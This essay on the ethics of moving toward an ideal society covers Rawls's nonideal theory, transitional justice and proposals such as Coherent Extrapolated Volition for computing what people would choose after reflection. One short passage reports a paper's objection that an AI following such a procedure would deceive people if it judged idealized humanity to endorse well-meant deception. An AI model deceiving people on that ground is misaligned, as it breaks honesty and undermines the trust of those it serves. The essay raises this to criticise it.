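# The ethics of moving toward an ideal: Rawls's nonideal theory, transitional justice and the endpoint of idealized reflection

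## What a transition is and what it means to compute an ideal

The ethics of transition is the part of political philosophy that deals with how people may move from an unjust society toward a just one. A transition is the sequence of steps from the present society to the intended one. Philosophers have written a great deal about intended societies but less about the steps, even though most people would have to live through them.

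Knowing exactly where a society should end up does not settle what anyone may do to get it there. Suppose everyone in a country of large estates knew that the land ought to belong, in roughly equal shares, to the families who farm it. The government could seize the estates next month. It could buy the owners out over thirty years with tax money, some of it from the farming families themselves. Or it could tax inheritances heavily and wait for the owners to die. All three routes lead to the same distribution of land, but they impose losses on different people and leave the landless without land for very different lengths of time.

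Some people have proposed that a machine could work out which arrangements humanity would choose after long and careful thought. Someone with this result could tell an objector "you would agree with this if you thought about it for longer", and could be right. Being right would not settle what they may do to bring those arrangements about, and a good deal of earlier philosophy bears on that question.

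### Ideal and nonideal theory

Descriptions of perfect societies are old. The philosopher Jaggar lists Plato's *Republic*, More's *Utopia* and the ideal of pure communism, and credits Ingrid Robeyns with naming such models mythical Paradise Islands. The modern vocabulary comes from John Rawls (1921–2002), the American philosopher whose *A Theory of Justice* appeared in 1971. Ideal theory is the theory of "what a perfectly just society would be like", in Rawls's phrase, quoted in the reference entry *Ideal and nonideal theory* (2015). Rawls's own version assumes that everyone complies with the demands of justice and that conditions are favourable enough for a just society to work. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Rawls*, the first assumption rules out crime and aggressive war. The second rules out hunger so severe that it overwhelms people's capacity for moral reasoning,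 and states that are failing or fighting famine.

Nonideal theory is about what to do when people or institutions are unjust or conditions are unfavourable. Rawls admitted that he gave it only a few pages. He thought ideal theory had to come first because it offered "the only basis for the systematic grasp" of these more pressing problems. Critics have disputed that claim ever since.

Barrett (2026), in *Ideal and Non-Ideal Theory*, uses a broader definition of ideal theory, as any theorizing that aims to characterize perfect justice. This leaves open whether everyone in the perfect society obeys its rules. The broader definition is probably more useful for thinking about transitions, because a society worth aiming at may need courts and police for people who break its laws, and a definition that requires everyone to obey would exclude it.

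In much of the debate about ideal theory, philosophers have been arguing about different things. Valentini (2012), in *Ideal vs. Non-ideal Theory*, found that they use "ideal" and "non-ideal" to draw three different contrasts.

One distinction is between full and partial compliance, which concerns what a person owes when others are not doing their part. Valentini imagines Sandra, a very wealthy woman in an unjust society. Her fair share is the amount that would end poverty if all the other wealthy people gave theirs, but they don't. If she could give far more without much sacrifice, many would think she ought to. Valentini also imagines Jason, who knows that a large enough protest would keep an activist from being unjustly imprisoned, but nobody else will turn up. Protesting alone would achieve nothing and would make him enemies, so it isn't obvious that he still has to do it. Valentini doubts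 that any single principle covers both cases, and suggests only that people ought to do what is reasonably within their power.

Valentini next contrasts utopian and realistic theories, which differ over how far facts about human beings should limit the demands of justice. G. A. Cohen held that they shouldn't limit them at all, because justice is one value among several and facts matter only when people decide which rules to adopt. Rawls took moderate scarcity and limited altruism into account. The political realists think he assumed too much good behaviour, and want to account for selfishness and corruptibility as well. Valentini uses an example to show the drawbacks of each approach. Suppose justice really requires the wealthy to give away 60% of their income. Hardly anyone will act on a theory that says so. A theory that took their selfishness as given might require only 1%, but it would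 then obscure how badly they were behaving. She concludes that the right amount of realism depends on what the theory is for.

The ethics of transition belongs under the remaining contrast, between end-state and transitional theory. End-state theory describes the long-term goal, and transitional theory describes how people might reach it or, in Rawls's phrase, how it might be "worked toward, usually in gradual steps". Rawls set tests that each step has to pass. The other two contrasts still matter, since any real transition takes place among people who fall short of justice and under limits on what they can do. But someone could settle how much Sandra should give, and how selfish a theory should assume her neighbours to be, without saying how her society should change.

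A step toward an ideal need not be part of the ideal. Valentini mentions the example of affirmative action. One might argue that such programmes would be unjust in a society without racial discrimination, but that a society full of racial prejudice ought to have them. If that is right, we cannot judge a step only by whether the ideal society would include it.

### Idealized reflection and computed ideals

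Rawls reached his ideal by philosophical argument. Another way is to ask what people would choose after idealized reflection, which is the thinking they would do with full information, enough time and better reasoning.

In the simplest cases, a person is mistaken about a fact, like someone who reaches for a glass of bleach believing that it holds water. In one sense this person wants what is in the glass, but in a more important sense they don't, because they wouldn't want it if they knew what it was. A post on the forum LessWrong, co-written by crazy88, traces this idea from Henry Sidgwick in 1874 through Rawls to John Harsanyi and Peter Railton in the 1980s, and points out a problem with it. Someone who wants to see a film should look up the session times, but a fully informed version of them already knows the times and so has no wish to look them up. Several philosophers, including Railton,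 therefore ask what the informed version would want the uninformed one to want. The problem seems to matter for whole societies too, since institutions that suit people who have finished reflecting may work badly for people who haven't.

A computed ideal is the social arrangement that, according to a specified procedure, people would choose after idealized reflection. The best-known proposal of this kind is Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), or CEV. He proposed that a very powerful AI should act on "our wish if we knew more, thought faster" and had grown up farther together, to the extent that people's extrapolated wishes agree. He meant CEV as a starting point that those wishes could then revise or replace.

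In a comment under crazy88's post, Yudkowsky explains what it means to compute an ideal by comparing the task to writing a chess program. A program can't carry out an instruction to make good moves, meaning wise and well-informed ones that it will not later regret, until the programmer defines a good move as one that leads to a win and supplies a rule for recognizing a win. No real computer can search every possible game, but the definition gives programmers an exact target to approximate. Yudkowsky sketches a similar procedure for human beings, in which we would build a model that predicts a person's decisions, separate the person's values from their beliefs about the world, put in more accurate beliefs, and run the model again. With accurate beliefs, the modeled bleach drinker wants water. Yudkowsky grants that an accurate model of a human being would be a mess and that getting coherent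 advice out of it would be hard. The glass of bleach is an easy case because the values are clear and only a belief is wrong.

The word "reports" in the definition matters because reports can be false, and a procedure's name doesn't guarantee anything about its output. Yudkowsky remarks that he could apply the label "volition-extrapolating" to a process that imagines a man replaced by a potted plant and decodes the waving of its leaves.

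### Three questions that are easy to run together

Even a true report describes only what people would choose. Someone who wants to act on it still has three questions to answer.

The endpoint is the verdict that idealized reflection reaches, or the society that embodies it. Some theorists hold that what people would want after ideal reflection is what makes an arrangement right, so a true report of that verdict settles whether the endpoint is right. *Position* (2026), a paper on what AI systems should aim at, objects that under coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) the standard of correctness remains what humanity would want. An AI following CEV would therefore deceive people if it concluded that idealized humanity endorses some well-meant deception. The paper instead proposes a floor of requirements, including honesty and lawfulness, that even extrapolated wishes may not override. Someone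 who takes this view could accept that the report is true and still think the endpoint wrong.

One question about a transition is whether its costs are acceptable. A transition cost is a loss or wrong that someone suffers because of the route to an ideal, not because of the ideal itself. If a landlord earns less under fairer rent laws, that isn't a transition cost, because the loss comes from the fairer arrangement. But a tenant bears a transition cost if her building is demolished to make way for new housing and she spends a winter in a car before any of it is ready. Valentini gives a much larger example: a just social order that people could reach quickly only by starting a civil war. However just that order is, its justice doesn't help the people who die in the war or show that anyone was entitled to start it.

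Rawls separated the question of what justice requires from the question of whether anyone may force people who reject the endpoint to go along. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, he treated the legitimate use of political power as conceptually prior to his own theory of justice. Citizens of a free society disagree about religion and about how to live, but a country can have only one law on any given matter. Rawls answered that coercion is fully proper only under a constitution whose essentials all citizens can reasonably be expected to endorse, and can endorse freely rather than because somebody dominates them, manipulates them or keeps them uninformed.

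Rawls's test is whether people can reasonably be expected to accept a law, so an actual refusal does not automatically count against it. A defender of computed ideals might use this to justify enforcing an ideal that some people reject. But Rawls also held that conscientious people will answer the deepest questions differently because their lives have been different, and that reasonable citizens who understand this will not impose their own worldview on one another, even when they believe it is true and have the votes to enforce it. On that view, having the correct answer about the endpoint does not by itself give anyone the right to enforce it.

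The answers can also differ in practice. A transition might cost nobody any money and still be forced on people who don't want it. A society could also agree unanimously on its goal and then ruin a tenth of its members while pursuing it.

### A hundred people and arrangement R

All three questions arise in an imaginary community of 100 people who live under unjust institutions. A procedure correctly determines that people would choose a different arrangement, R, after reflection. Sixty people accept R now, 25 reject it but would accept it after reflection, and 15 would reject it even then. Reaching R takes ten years, during which 20 people, including some from each group, lose their homes or livelihoods.

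We assume here that the procedure works correctly, although any real procedure would need a great deal of checking before we could say that. Without this assumption, doubts about the report would make it hard to examine anything else. If a true report would not be enough to justify a step, a doubtful one would not be either.

The phrase "people would choose R" also leaves out how their choices are combined. After reflection, 85 people choose R and 15 do not, so some rule has to turn a hundred verdicts into one. The rule could be a simple majority, but Yudkowsky wanted the strength and clarity of preferences to count, so that a weak and muddled preference of 60% of humanity might lose to a strong and clear one of 10%. Under a rule like that, 15 determined objectors could perhaps have stopped R. In this case, the procedure has weighed their objections by whatever rule is right, and R has come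 out ahead.

The 25 are present dissenters, who reject the destination now but would accept it after idealized reflection. The 15 are settled dissenters, who would still reject it after such reflection. Today we could tell the two groups apart only by using the report, because both reject the destination and may well give the same reasons. A reformer can truthfully tell a present dissenter that more thought would change his mind. A settled dissenter's refusal does not come from haste or missing information, since reflection would have corrected for those, so the reformer cannot truthfully tell him the same.

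The 20 people who lose their homes or livelihoods come from all of these groups. If the losses were proportional to group size, the 20 would include 12 people who accept R now, 5 present dissenters and 3 settled dissenters. The 12 wanted R, but that doesn't mean they agreed to lose a home or livelihood for it. The 3 settled dissenters would lose theirs for a society that no amount of thinking would bring them to accept.

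## Rawls on moving from an unjust society toward a just one

Rawls defines nonideal theory in *The Law of Peoples* (1999), a book about how reasonably just countries should behave toward other countries and how they might bring about a world in which every society respects human rights and fights only in self-defence. He describes nonideal theory as a search for policies that are "morally permissible and politically possible as well as likely to be effective" (p. 89). The last condition gives Rawls another reason to put ideal theory first, since without at least an outline of the ideal nobody could say what a policy was meant to achieve.

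### Three tests for a step

Each test can rule out a policy that passes the other two. Suppose the government in the country of large estates has a loyal army. It could take the owners' children hostage until the owners signed over the deeds. This is politically possible, and it would probably work, since most parents would sign. But threatening children to get their parents' land isn't morally permissible.

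Now suppose the government offers to buy the estates at a fair price over thirty years. We can assume this would wrong nobody, and that the farming families would end up with the land if the law passed. But the owners and their relatives hold two thirds of the seats in parliament and will vote against it, so the policy is not politically possible.

The government might instead give tenants a right to buy their farms at the market price. The owners vote for this law because no tenant can afford to buy. It passes easily and wrongs nobody, but it fails on effectiveness, since the same families still own the same estates ten years later.

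Political possibility can change within a few years. The owners might lose their majority at the next election, so reformers who want the buy-out have a reason to wait or campaign, but an election would not make taking children hostage any more acceptable.

The tests also call for different kinds of knowledge. The most detailed reading of Rawls on this subject is A. John Simmons's 2010 article *Ideal and nonideal theory*, which has the same title as the reference entry. Hendrix (2010) explains in *Where Should We Expect Social Change in Non-Ideal Theory?* that Simmons leaves permissibility to moral and political philosophers, but thinks possibility and effectiveness are more naturally questions for political scientists, economists and psychologists. Rawls likewise thought that philosophers had little to add about how to bring other societies to the goal, which takes political wisdom and some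 luck. A computed ideal wouldn't help much here either, because a reformer who knows that 85 out of 100 people would choose R after reflection still doesn't know how they will vote next spring.

### Noncompliance and unfavourable conditions

Rawls divides nonideal theory into two parts, based on the obstacle to justice. The first deals with noncompliance, where people or governments refuse to do what justice requires. His international examples are outlaw states, which violate human rights or go to war for their own advantage. The second deals with unfavourable conditions, such as those of burdened societies, which threaten nobody but lack the political traditions, skills or resources to govern themselves well.

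Rawls allows outsiders to do much more to an outlaw state than to a burdened society, against which he rules out force altogether. They may criticize an outlaw state publicly, refuse it economic help, fight it in self-defence and, in grave cases, intervene to protect human rights. Rawls imagines a developed society resembling the Aztecs, which leaves its neighbours alone but keeps slaves and sacrifices some of them in its temples. Outsiders should begin by persuading its members that they cannot take part in international cooperation while these practices continue. Force becomes acceptable only if the violations are egregious and sanctions have failed.

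In practice the two kinds of obstacle are hard to separate. Hendrix points out that people who block reforms often believe they are entitled to, for instance because they think a market society lets them pursue their own interests by any legal means. He also suggests counting some ignorance as an unfavourable condition, since people who don't know what a just society looks like are not to blame for failing to build one. On that suggestion, the 25 people who reject R now but would accept it after reflection are more like a burdened society than an outlaw state, and a reformer would be mistaken to treat them as wrongdoers, even if the reformer were right about R.

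### A duty to help that comes to an end

Rawls holds that well-ordered peoples have a duty to assist burdened societies. Well-ordered peoples are liberal democracies and "decent" societies, which are not liberal but respect human rights and consult their members. He thinks money is often essential to this assistance but not enough, because a country's political culture matters more than its resources. He cites Japan, which did well with few resources, and Argentina, which has had serious difficulties despite having many.

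Rawls admits there is no easy recipe for changing a political culture, but one of his examples is encouraging. China tried to slow its population growth with harsh restrictions on family size. The Indian state of Kerala instead gave women education, property and a part in politics. According to figures he takes from the economist Amartya Sen, the birth rate fell from 2.8 to 2.0 in China between 1979 and 1991, and from 3.0 to 1.8 in Kerala. This suggests that the policy without coercion was also more effective, though it is only one comparison and Kerala differed from China in many other ways.

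The duty of assistance has a target and a cut-off point. The target is a society that can manage its own affairs under liberal or decent institutions, and the duty ends when the society reaches it, even if its people are still fairly poor. Rawls illustrates this with two equally wealthy countries that have reached the target. One decides to save more and industrialize, while the other prefers a more pastoral and leisurely life. Some decades later the first is twice as rich. Rawls thinks the richer country owes the other nothing, since both chose freely. Under a principle without a target, the richer country would owe tax for as long as any gap remained, which he finds unacceptable.

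Rawls calls the duty of assistance "a principle of transition" and compares it to a generation's duty to save for later ones. Both duties end once just institutions are in place. This cut-off limits the helpers' power as well as their spending, because those who help another society are in a good position to run it, and without a stated target they could always find a reason to stay. Rawls tells them not to act paternalistically, because the purpose of their help is the other society's freedom and equality.

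The target is also lower than full justice. A decent society meets it, although by liberal standards such a society doesn't treat its members as equals. So even outsiders who knew exactly what a fully just society would look like would have to stop at the target and leave any further change to the society's own members.

### When a society may limit liberty now to secure it later

Reformers inside a country face a different temptation, which is to restrict people's liberties during the reform. Rawls discusses this in *A Theory of Justice* (revised edition, 1999), where he derives principles of justice from the "original position", an imagined meeting at which people choose rules for their society behind a veil of ignorance. They don't know whether they will be rich or poor, what talents they have or what they believe about religion. Rawls argues that they would give everyone the same basic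 liberties, including freedom of conscience and political rights. They would allow economic inequalities only if everyone has a fair chance at the better positions and the inequalities benefit the worst off. They would also put liberty first, so that a society could not trade away basic liberties to grow richer.

In section 26, Rawls allows an exception for societies in which people cannot yet exercise these liberties effectively. Such a society may restrict these liberties, but only as far as necessary "to prepare the way for the time when [the restrictions] are no longer justified".

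Just after a civil war, armed militias might control a country's polling stations, and its government might postpone elections for three years. If the government delays because investors like stability, it is trading liberty for wealth, which Rawls forbids. If it needs the time to disarm the militias so that people can vote freely, he might permit the delay. If it disarmed them in eighteen months, it would have no justification for delaying elections further.

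Section 39 adds that where some people have less liberty than others, the inequality must be acceptable to those who have less. The course of change must also eventually create conditions in which the restrictions are no longer justified. Rawls considers restrictions on some liberties much harder to justify than restrictions on others. He thinks unequal political rights may have been a permissible adjustment to the circumstances of the eighteenth century, but serfdom, slavery and religious intolerance certainly were not.

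These conditions depend heavily on a prediction. A government that postpones an election has to predict that the delay will lead to a freer country, and it will stay in office if people believe this. Rawls doesn't say in these passages who should check the prediction. His rule still helps critics of such a government, who can ask what has to change before the vote can go ahead, and then watch whether the government is working to change it.

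### Slavery as an alternative to killing prisoners

Despite his objections to slavery, Rawls describes one case in which introducing it might be an improvement. Several city-states that have always killed their prisoners of war sign a treaty to keep them as slaves instead. Rawls thinks this form of slavery may be less unjust than the existing custom, and that the treaty seems defensible as an advance on it.

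Rawls judges the change from the position of the person with the least liberty, who is a slave under the treaty and would have been dead without it. The benefit to the slave owners plays no part in this argument. Other details of the case also matter to it. Everyone risks capture, so the citizens who accept the treaty may become slaves under it. The cities are more or less equal. Slavery does not pass to a captive's children, and owners must not treat the slaves too severely. Rawls also expects the arrangement to be temporary, because each city would rather have its own people back than keep foreign slaves.

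The defence could fail if any of these details changed. If the cities became willing to exchange prisoners, death would no longer be the alternative, and slavery looked acceptable only in comparison with death. A captive's children would not have been executed after a battle, so enslaving them would not save them from death. If one city became so strong that its citizens were never captured, they would be supporting a form of slavery that only other people could suffer. Rawls also rejects any appeal to what slavery might contribute to a higher culture.

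Rawls's prediction that the cities will give up slavery is the weakest part of his case. He says only that "in time" they will "presumably" do so. But enslaving prisoners, unlike killing them, gives owners a financial interest in the practice. Owners might oppose an exchange of prisoners, or press for another war when they ran short of labour. The treaty would then save lives but make slavery harder to abolish. Under Rawls's own condition about the course of change, the treaty's supporters would need some reason to think that it brought an exchange of prisoners nearer.

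### How Simmons measures effectiveness

Simmons's reading applies to steps like these, which improve things now but may make later improvement harder. In the passages Hendrix quotes, Simmons takes "likely to be effective" to mean likely to be effective as part of a strategy for ending all of a society's injustices. The nearest available improvement can therefore be the wrong step if it prevents society from becoming fully just later. Hendrix reports that, on this view, reformers may sometimes have to choose a policy that is morally worse in the short term because the alternatives would permanently block further progress. Philosophers compare this to crossing a mountain range, where the route to the highest peak may lead downhill for a while.

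Suppose the owners in our land-reform country offer to halve all rents next year in return for a constitutional clause that forbids any redistribution of land. The government could instead spend five years surveying the estates and setting up a land tax, which would do nothing for the tenants in the meantime but would make a buy-out possible afterwards. Someone who compared only next year's results would take the lower rents. On Simmons's reading, the government should choose the survey and the tax, provided it is permissible to leave the tenants paying full rent for another five years.

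Simmons also follows Rawls in holding that the gravity of an injustice affects which injustices should be addressed first. Rawls says people have a natural duty to remove injustices, "beginning with the most grievous", which he identifies by how far they depart from perfect justice. The priority of liberty gives some guidance, since it makes slavery more urgent than unfair wages. Beyond that, Rawls calls this idea of distance from perfect justice extremely rough and leaves the measurement largely to intuition.

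The step that ends the gravest injustice soonest may not be the one that best serves long-term progress toward justice. Suppose the city-states could either sign the slavery treaty this year or spend another ten years negotiating a treaty to exchange prisoners. Suppose also that once slavery began, the new owners would permanently block any exchange. If only progress to full justice mattered, the cities should wait. But they would go on killing prisoners for those ten years, which is about as grave as injustice gets. A strategist who recommends waiting needs to show that it is permissible to let those prisoners die for the sake of a better treaty.

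Hendrix doubts that reformers should begin from an explicit ideal. He accepts that the idea of an improvement may depend logically on some idea of a just society. But people's moral judgements may be products of the unjust power relations around them, and he suggests that we may do best to start with injustices we already know how to reduce. A correct report about R would answer his worry about the goal, but he also argues that nobody can tell which reforms lead toward a just society without knowing which obstacles will give way. He contrasts three accounts of the main obstacle. For Mill it is inherited custom that people have never examined, for Marx it is the way production is organized, and for Foucault it is a mixture of institutions and accepted knowledge that keeps reproducing itself. Reformers who agreed completely about R could therefore still disagree about whether to reform education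 or production first.

### Where the limits of the permissible come from

Much of this depends on the word "permissible", which, as Hendrix notes, neither Rawls nor Simmons defines very precisely. Hendrix takes it to mean that a policy must not infringe anyone's legitimate moral interests too profoundly. We can't simply take the answer from the principles for a just society, because those principles assume full compliance, and Rawls says that where people do not comply, "it is possible that they no longer hold".

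Rawls does set some definite prohibitions. In *The Law of Peoples*, he writes that the rules of war set lines that armies must not cross except in supreme emergencies, and that armies may weigh harms and benefits only within those lines. He condemns the firebombing of Tokyo and the atomic bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki as very grave wrongs. In *A Theory of Justice*, he imagines a psychological process that could convert two competent adults to each other's religion against their wishes, after which both would conscientiously accept their new beliefs. He says we still may not do this to them, so he does not think later agreement is enough to justify the means used to produce it.

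Another possible source is what Rawls calls natural duties, such as the duty not to injure people and the duty to help those in need. He says we owe these to everyone, whatever institutions we share with them. Steinhoff, in *Unsavoury Implications of A Theory of Justice and The Law of Peoples*, argues that the original position cannot produce duties this wide. The people in it belong to a single society and want to protect themselves. They can rely on one another to keep whatever rules they adopt, but they cannot rely on foreigners to do so. A rule against enslaving members of their own society would protect them as well as a rule against enslaving anyone, and it would restrict them less. So they would choose the narrower rule, which would not protect foreigners from them.

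The argument is strong if the people in the original position know which society they belong to. An original position that included everyone in the world would avoid it, since anyone there might turn out to be the foreigner. But Rawls rejected that design for international justice because he thought using it would mean assuming, without argument, that only liberal societies are acceptable. Wider natural duties also wouldn't settle most questions about transitions. Almost every land reform leaves somebody worse off for a time, and a duty not to injure people doesn't determine how much loss a government may impose, or on whom.

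### Arvan's nonideal original position

The philosopher Marcus Arvan has tried to fill this gap with a modified version of Rawls's method. *A Non-Ideal Theory of Justice* (Arvan 2008) begins with two ways of reaching the same just society. One imposes mild to moderate burdens, such as daily inconveniences and public protests, for twenty years. The other imposes severe burdens, including mass unemployment and poverty, for only five. Arvan asks which of the two, if either, justice permits, and adds that there may be no permissible route, because every one might burden people too heavily.

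In 2008 he answered that we should respond to injustice in whatever way best satisfies the preferences people would have if they were rational, adequately informed, broadly moral and convinced of the correct theory of justice. This resembles a computed ideal, except that people's idealized preferences now determine how to reach the ideal as well as what it is. A procedure that could be used to predict whether people would choose R could presumably also be used to predict whether they would choose to spend ten years reaching it, with 20 people losing their homes or livelihoods in the process.

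Arvan's later article, *Nonideal Justice as Nonideal Fairness*, describes the method in more detail. The people in his nonideal original position represent all the citizens of an actual, unjust society. They know in general terms what its injustices are, but not which citizen, present or future, they will turn out to be. They all want to achieve the ideal, other things being equal, but they weigh it against what Arvan calls nonideal costs, which include the costs of reform and of the injustice that made reform necessary. One of his examples is the Affordable Care Act, the American health insurance law of 2010, which required businesses and insurers to pay for sick people who might have been healthier if the country had always had a just health system.

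Arvan argues that people in this position would want to win others over to the ideal, weigh it rationally against the drawbacks of pursuing it, and be able to act on the balance they thought best. They would therefore want to be able to join grassroots movements that are open to anyone who sincerely shares the ideal. They would also give victims of injustice extra bargaining power in proportion to how badly they are oppressed, perhaps through leadership positions or additional votes. He thinks libertarians and Marxists could use the same method with their own ideals.

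These conclusions are mostly about who should decide, and they don't settle whether the twenty-year route is better than the five-year one. In the later article, Arvan considers a similar choice between a quick, violent revolution and slow reform. He offers his model as a way to examine the choice but doesn't say which option is better. This may be reasonable, since the answer could depend on the society, but it leaves reformers without even a rough limit on how much hardship they may impose.

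Another objection is that everyone in the meeting accepts the ideal, although each of them might turn out to be a real person who rejects it. Arvan discusses this as an apparent contradiction, and replies that justice holds people to their duties whether or not they feel motivated to fulfill them. That answers the charge of inconsistency, but it does less for the people who disagree. In the community of 100, anyone behind the veil might turn out to be one of the 40 who now reject R (the 25 whom reflection would win over and the 15 whom it would not), so the meeting would consider their possible losses, but it would give no weight to their refusal. Only people who sincerely supported R could join the movements that then worked out how to reach it. If the losses fell in proportion to the size of each group, 8 of the 20 people who lost their homes or livelihoods would have had no say in those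 movements.

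## How far an uncertain destination should direct the next step

In the land-reform example, the government knew that its five-year survey of the estates would make a buy-out possible. Real governments rarely have that certainty when they have to decide whether to give up an improvement now for an ideal that they may have described wrongly and may never reach. Philosophers disagree about whether doing so is ever sensible.

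### Why the nearest improvement can be the wrong one

The economist Amartya Sen argued that reformers can compare two options without knowing the ideal. In *Against Ideal Guidance*, Wiens (2014) recounts Sen's example that nobody needs to know Everest is the highest mountain to work out that Mount McKinley is higher than Kilimanjaro. Simmons replies that a climber who wants to stand on the highest peak does need to know which one it is. Height stands for justice here, so reformers who simply make one improvement after another may end up short of the ideal, just as a climber who simply walks uphill may end up on top of a foothill.

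The image helps ideal theorists only if the landscape has several peaks. On a single smooth hill, every step up is also a step toward the top, so reformers can get there without knowing where it is. Barrett (2020), in *Social Reform in a Complex World*, gives two reasons to expect a rougher landscape.

He calls one of them combinatorial complexity. Two reforms may each make a society more just on their own but less just together. A country might gain from either generous welfare programmes or open borders, but if it adopted both, immigration might strain the programmes until they failed. Lipsey and Lancaster proved an economic version of this in 1956. If a market cannot meet all the conditions for efficiency, meeting more of the remaining ones does not necessarily make it more efficient. Barrett gives an everyday example in his 2026 survey of the debate. Someone whose favourite drink is gin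 and tonic may prefer rum and coke to gin and coke, even though rum and coke shares no ingredient with the favourite.

The other reason is transitional complexity, which concerns the order of reforms. Even if the country could manage open borders and generous welfare together, opening its borders first might reduce public support for welfare, and the welfare laws might never pass. Reforms can also create groups with an interest in keeping them, which Barrett calls lock-in, or provoke opponents into reversing them, which he calls backlash. His examples of backlash include the prohibition of alcohol and the Fugitive Slave Act, an 1850 American law requiring the return of people who had escaped from slavery.

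Without these two kinds of complexity, reformers could solve one problem at a time and never think about the ideal. Barrett concedes to ideal theorists that this method is incomplete, because somebody also has to consider how reforms fit together and which should come first. A description of the whole intended society seems well suited to that task.

However, a step toward the ideal, such as affirmative action, need not make a society look more like that ideal. Barrett therefore measures progress by how likely a society is to reach the ideal and how long it will take. These two measures can conflict, since a revolution may be faster than gradual reform if it succeeds but much less likely to succeed.

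### Gaus's example with four institutions

The philosopher Gerald Gaus argued in his book *The Tyranny of the Ideal* that anyone guided by an ideal will almost certainly have to choose between moving toward it and making things better now. Gaus (2018), replying to commentators on the book, illustrates this with a society that makes decisions in four areas: public goods, private goods, incomes and jobs. It can leave each area to markets, bureaucrats or voters, which gives 81 possible societies. With ten areas there would be 59,049.

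In the present society, bureaucrats provide the public goods and markets provide everything else. A democratic socialist gives this society 50 points for justice. In the socialist's ideal, which scores 100, markets provide private goods and voters decide everything else.

If voters took over public goods, the society would look more like the ideal. But incomes would still be very unequal, the wealthy might control the votes, and the score might drop to 40. If bureaucrats took over incomes instead, the score might rise to 60, but the society would move away from the ideal, which has no role for bureaucrats. Gaus calls this dilemma "The Choice".

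Gaus invented the scores, but he derived the general problem from Stuart Kauffman's NK model in evolutionary biology. An organism has N genes, and each interacts with K others. When K is zero, each gene contributes to fitness separately, so changing one gene changes fitness only a little and the landscape is smooth. When every gene interacts with all the others, an organism's fitness doesn't help predict the fitness of one that differs by a single gene. Gaus replaces genes with institutions and fitness with justice. He says The Choice becomes practically certain to arise as the number of institutions and the interactions between them grow.

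How often it arises in practice depends on how strongly real institutions interact. Gaus cites the fieldwork of Elinor and Vincent Ostrom, who found that changing one rule can greatly change an institution's outcomes because the rules depend on one another. But Barrett points out that societies are fairly stable and that some past reforms have succeeded, which would be surprising if every small change had unpredictable effects everywhere. He concludes that institutions interact too much for us to plan a route to the ideal, but not so much that deliberate reform is hopeless.

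### Predicting which steps lead there

The prediction objection is that reformers know too little about the ideal, and about how to reach it, to give up a fairly certain improvement for its sake. Part of the difficulty is what Gaus calls error inflation. An economist who predicts the effects of a higher minimum wage can check the prediction against what happens and correct the model, but nobody can do this for a society that has never existed. If the model is slightly wrong about wages and slightly wrong about company taxes, a prediction about changing both contains both errors, plus new ones about how the changes interact. A prediction about a society in which almost everything is different contains many more.

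Errors also accumulate over time. To know whether a law passed today leads toward the ideal, a reformer must predict how opponents will respond, how supporters will respond to them, and what people will invent in the meantime. Barrett cites research showing that the best forecasters can do surprisingly well five to ten years ahead but did little better than chance much further out. A thirty-year buy-out of the estates would run well past the period they can forecast well.

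In *Political Ideals and the Feasibility Frontier*, Wiens (2014) reaches a similar conclusion by asking what a society could do with its resources. He counts money, technology, institutions and people's motivation as resources. A society can convert one kind into another or invest some of it, for instance by using political goodwill now to build an institution that will make cooperation easier later. An ideal is feasible only if some series of conversions and investments leads to it from the present. Wiens thinks that working out whether such a series exists for a distant ideal is "beyond human cognitive capacity".

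The theorem about markets counts against trying to get as near to the ideal as we can. If one part of the ideal is out of reach, the best society we could reach may lack several of the other parts too, so trying to approximate the ideal could lead us away from that society.

The philosophers Eva Erman and Niklas Möller found several faults in Wiens's case against ideals. In *Against Ideal Guidance, Again*, Wiens (2022) accepts that they were largely correct and offers a simpler argument. Theorists usually choose an ideal by comparing societies under favourable assumptions, such as that citizens want to obey just laws. But a sensible long-term goal would be the best society that people could reach. A theorist has no grounds for saying that the ideal is the right goal without identifying the best reachable society and comparing the two. Once the theorist has identified that society, it can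 serve as the goal, and the ideal is no longer needed.

The argument is convincing against ideals that theorists describe without asking whether anyone could reach them. It has much less force against a theorist who considered only reachable societies from the start, since that theorist was looking for the right thing and faces only the practical difficulty of finding it. Wiens also allows that a society might do best by aiming at an ideal it will miss, perhaps because of how human motivation works, but he replies that anyone who claims this would have to show it by comparing the likely results of different aims.

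### Ideals that change on the way

A reformer who predicted every step correctly might still be heading for the wrong place. Karl Popper made this objection in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), in a passage that Barrett quotes. Popper calls it "futile" to set an ultimate aim and move toward it if the aim may change considerably on the way. Judged by the new aim, the steps so far may have led in the wrong direction, and anyone who then changes course runs the same risk again. Popper's alternative was to change institutions a little at a time and learn from the results. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* lists this approach as "piecemeal social engineering".

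Barrett points out that an ideal can change for two reasons. As people learn more, they may change their minds about what would be just. Or their principles may stay the same but call for different institutions because circumstances have changed. In the country of large estates, reformers might spend thirty years dividing the land into family farms, only for new machinery to make farms that size too small to live on. They would still believe that farming families should have a fair share of what the land produces, but equal plots would no longer provide it. Gaus expects us to re-evaluate an ideal drastically as we get closer to it, and says we may eventually spot it "in our rear-view mirror".

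Some ideal theorists accept all this and say that an ideal need only be a best guess that reformers revise as they learn. It might cover only some features of the just society. Barrett answers that if we expect to revise our ideal before we reach it, we still have little reason to give up much for it now. He would use it to choose between reforms that are about equally good on other grounds.

Barrett may be too strict here, because revising an ideal doesn't always change what we should do next. Reformers might be unsure whether the land should end up as family farms, cooperatives or public property with long leases. All three require an accurate record of who owns what, so the survey is worth doing whichever is best. A constitutional ban on redistribution would obstruct all three. A provisional ideal can usefully guide steps like these, although the guidance comes from what it shares with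 its rivals. When the next step depends on which ideal is right, Barrett's objection applies in full.

### Reforms that make later reforms easier

Barrett proposes making society more "progressive", by which he means better at improving itself. Reformers should compare policies by how just the results would be in the short term and how well placed each policy would leave people to make further improvements, which doesn't require knowing where the improvements will end.

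One response to an uncertain destination is to learn more. People may learn more from a new kind of policy than from a familiar one, and a modest change is easier to learn from than an upheaval in which many things change at once. Barrett thinks it can sometimes be right to choose a reform that does slightly less good now because we will learn more from it. He rules out experiments that impose severe risks on people who have not accepted them, or whose burdens fall systematically on people who are already disadvantaged.

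Another way is to keep policies easy to change, for example by giving a law an expiry date. But some reforms, such as the abolition of slavery, should be hard to reverse. Barrett therefore wants what he calls selection mechanisms, which keep the reforms that work and remove the ones that don't. A democracy might do this by monitoring its policies and voting on whether to continue them. A federal system might let regions try different policies at the same time and copy one another's successes. William MacAskill has applied a similar idea to humanity as a whole under the name viatopia.

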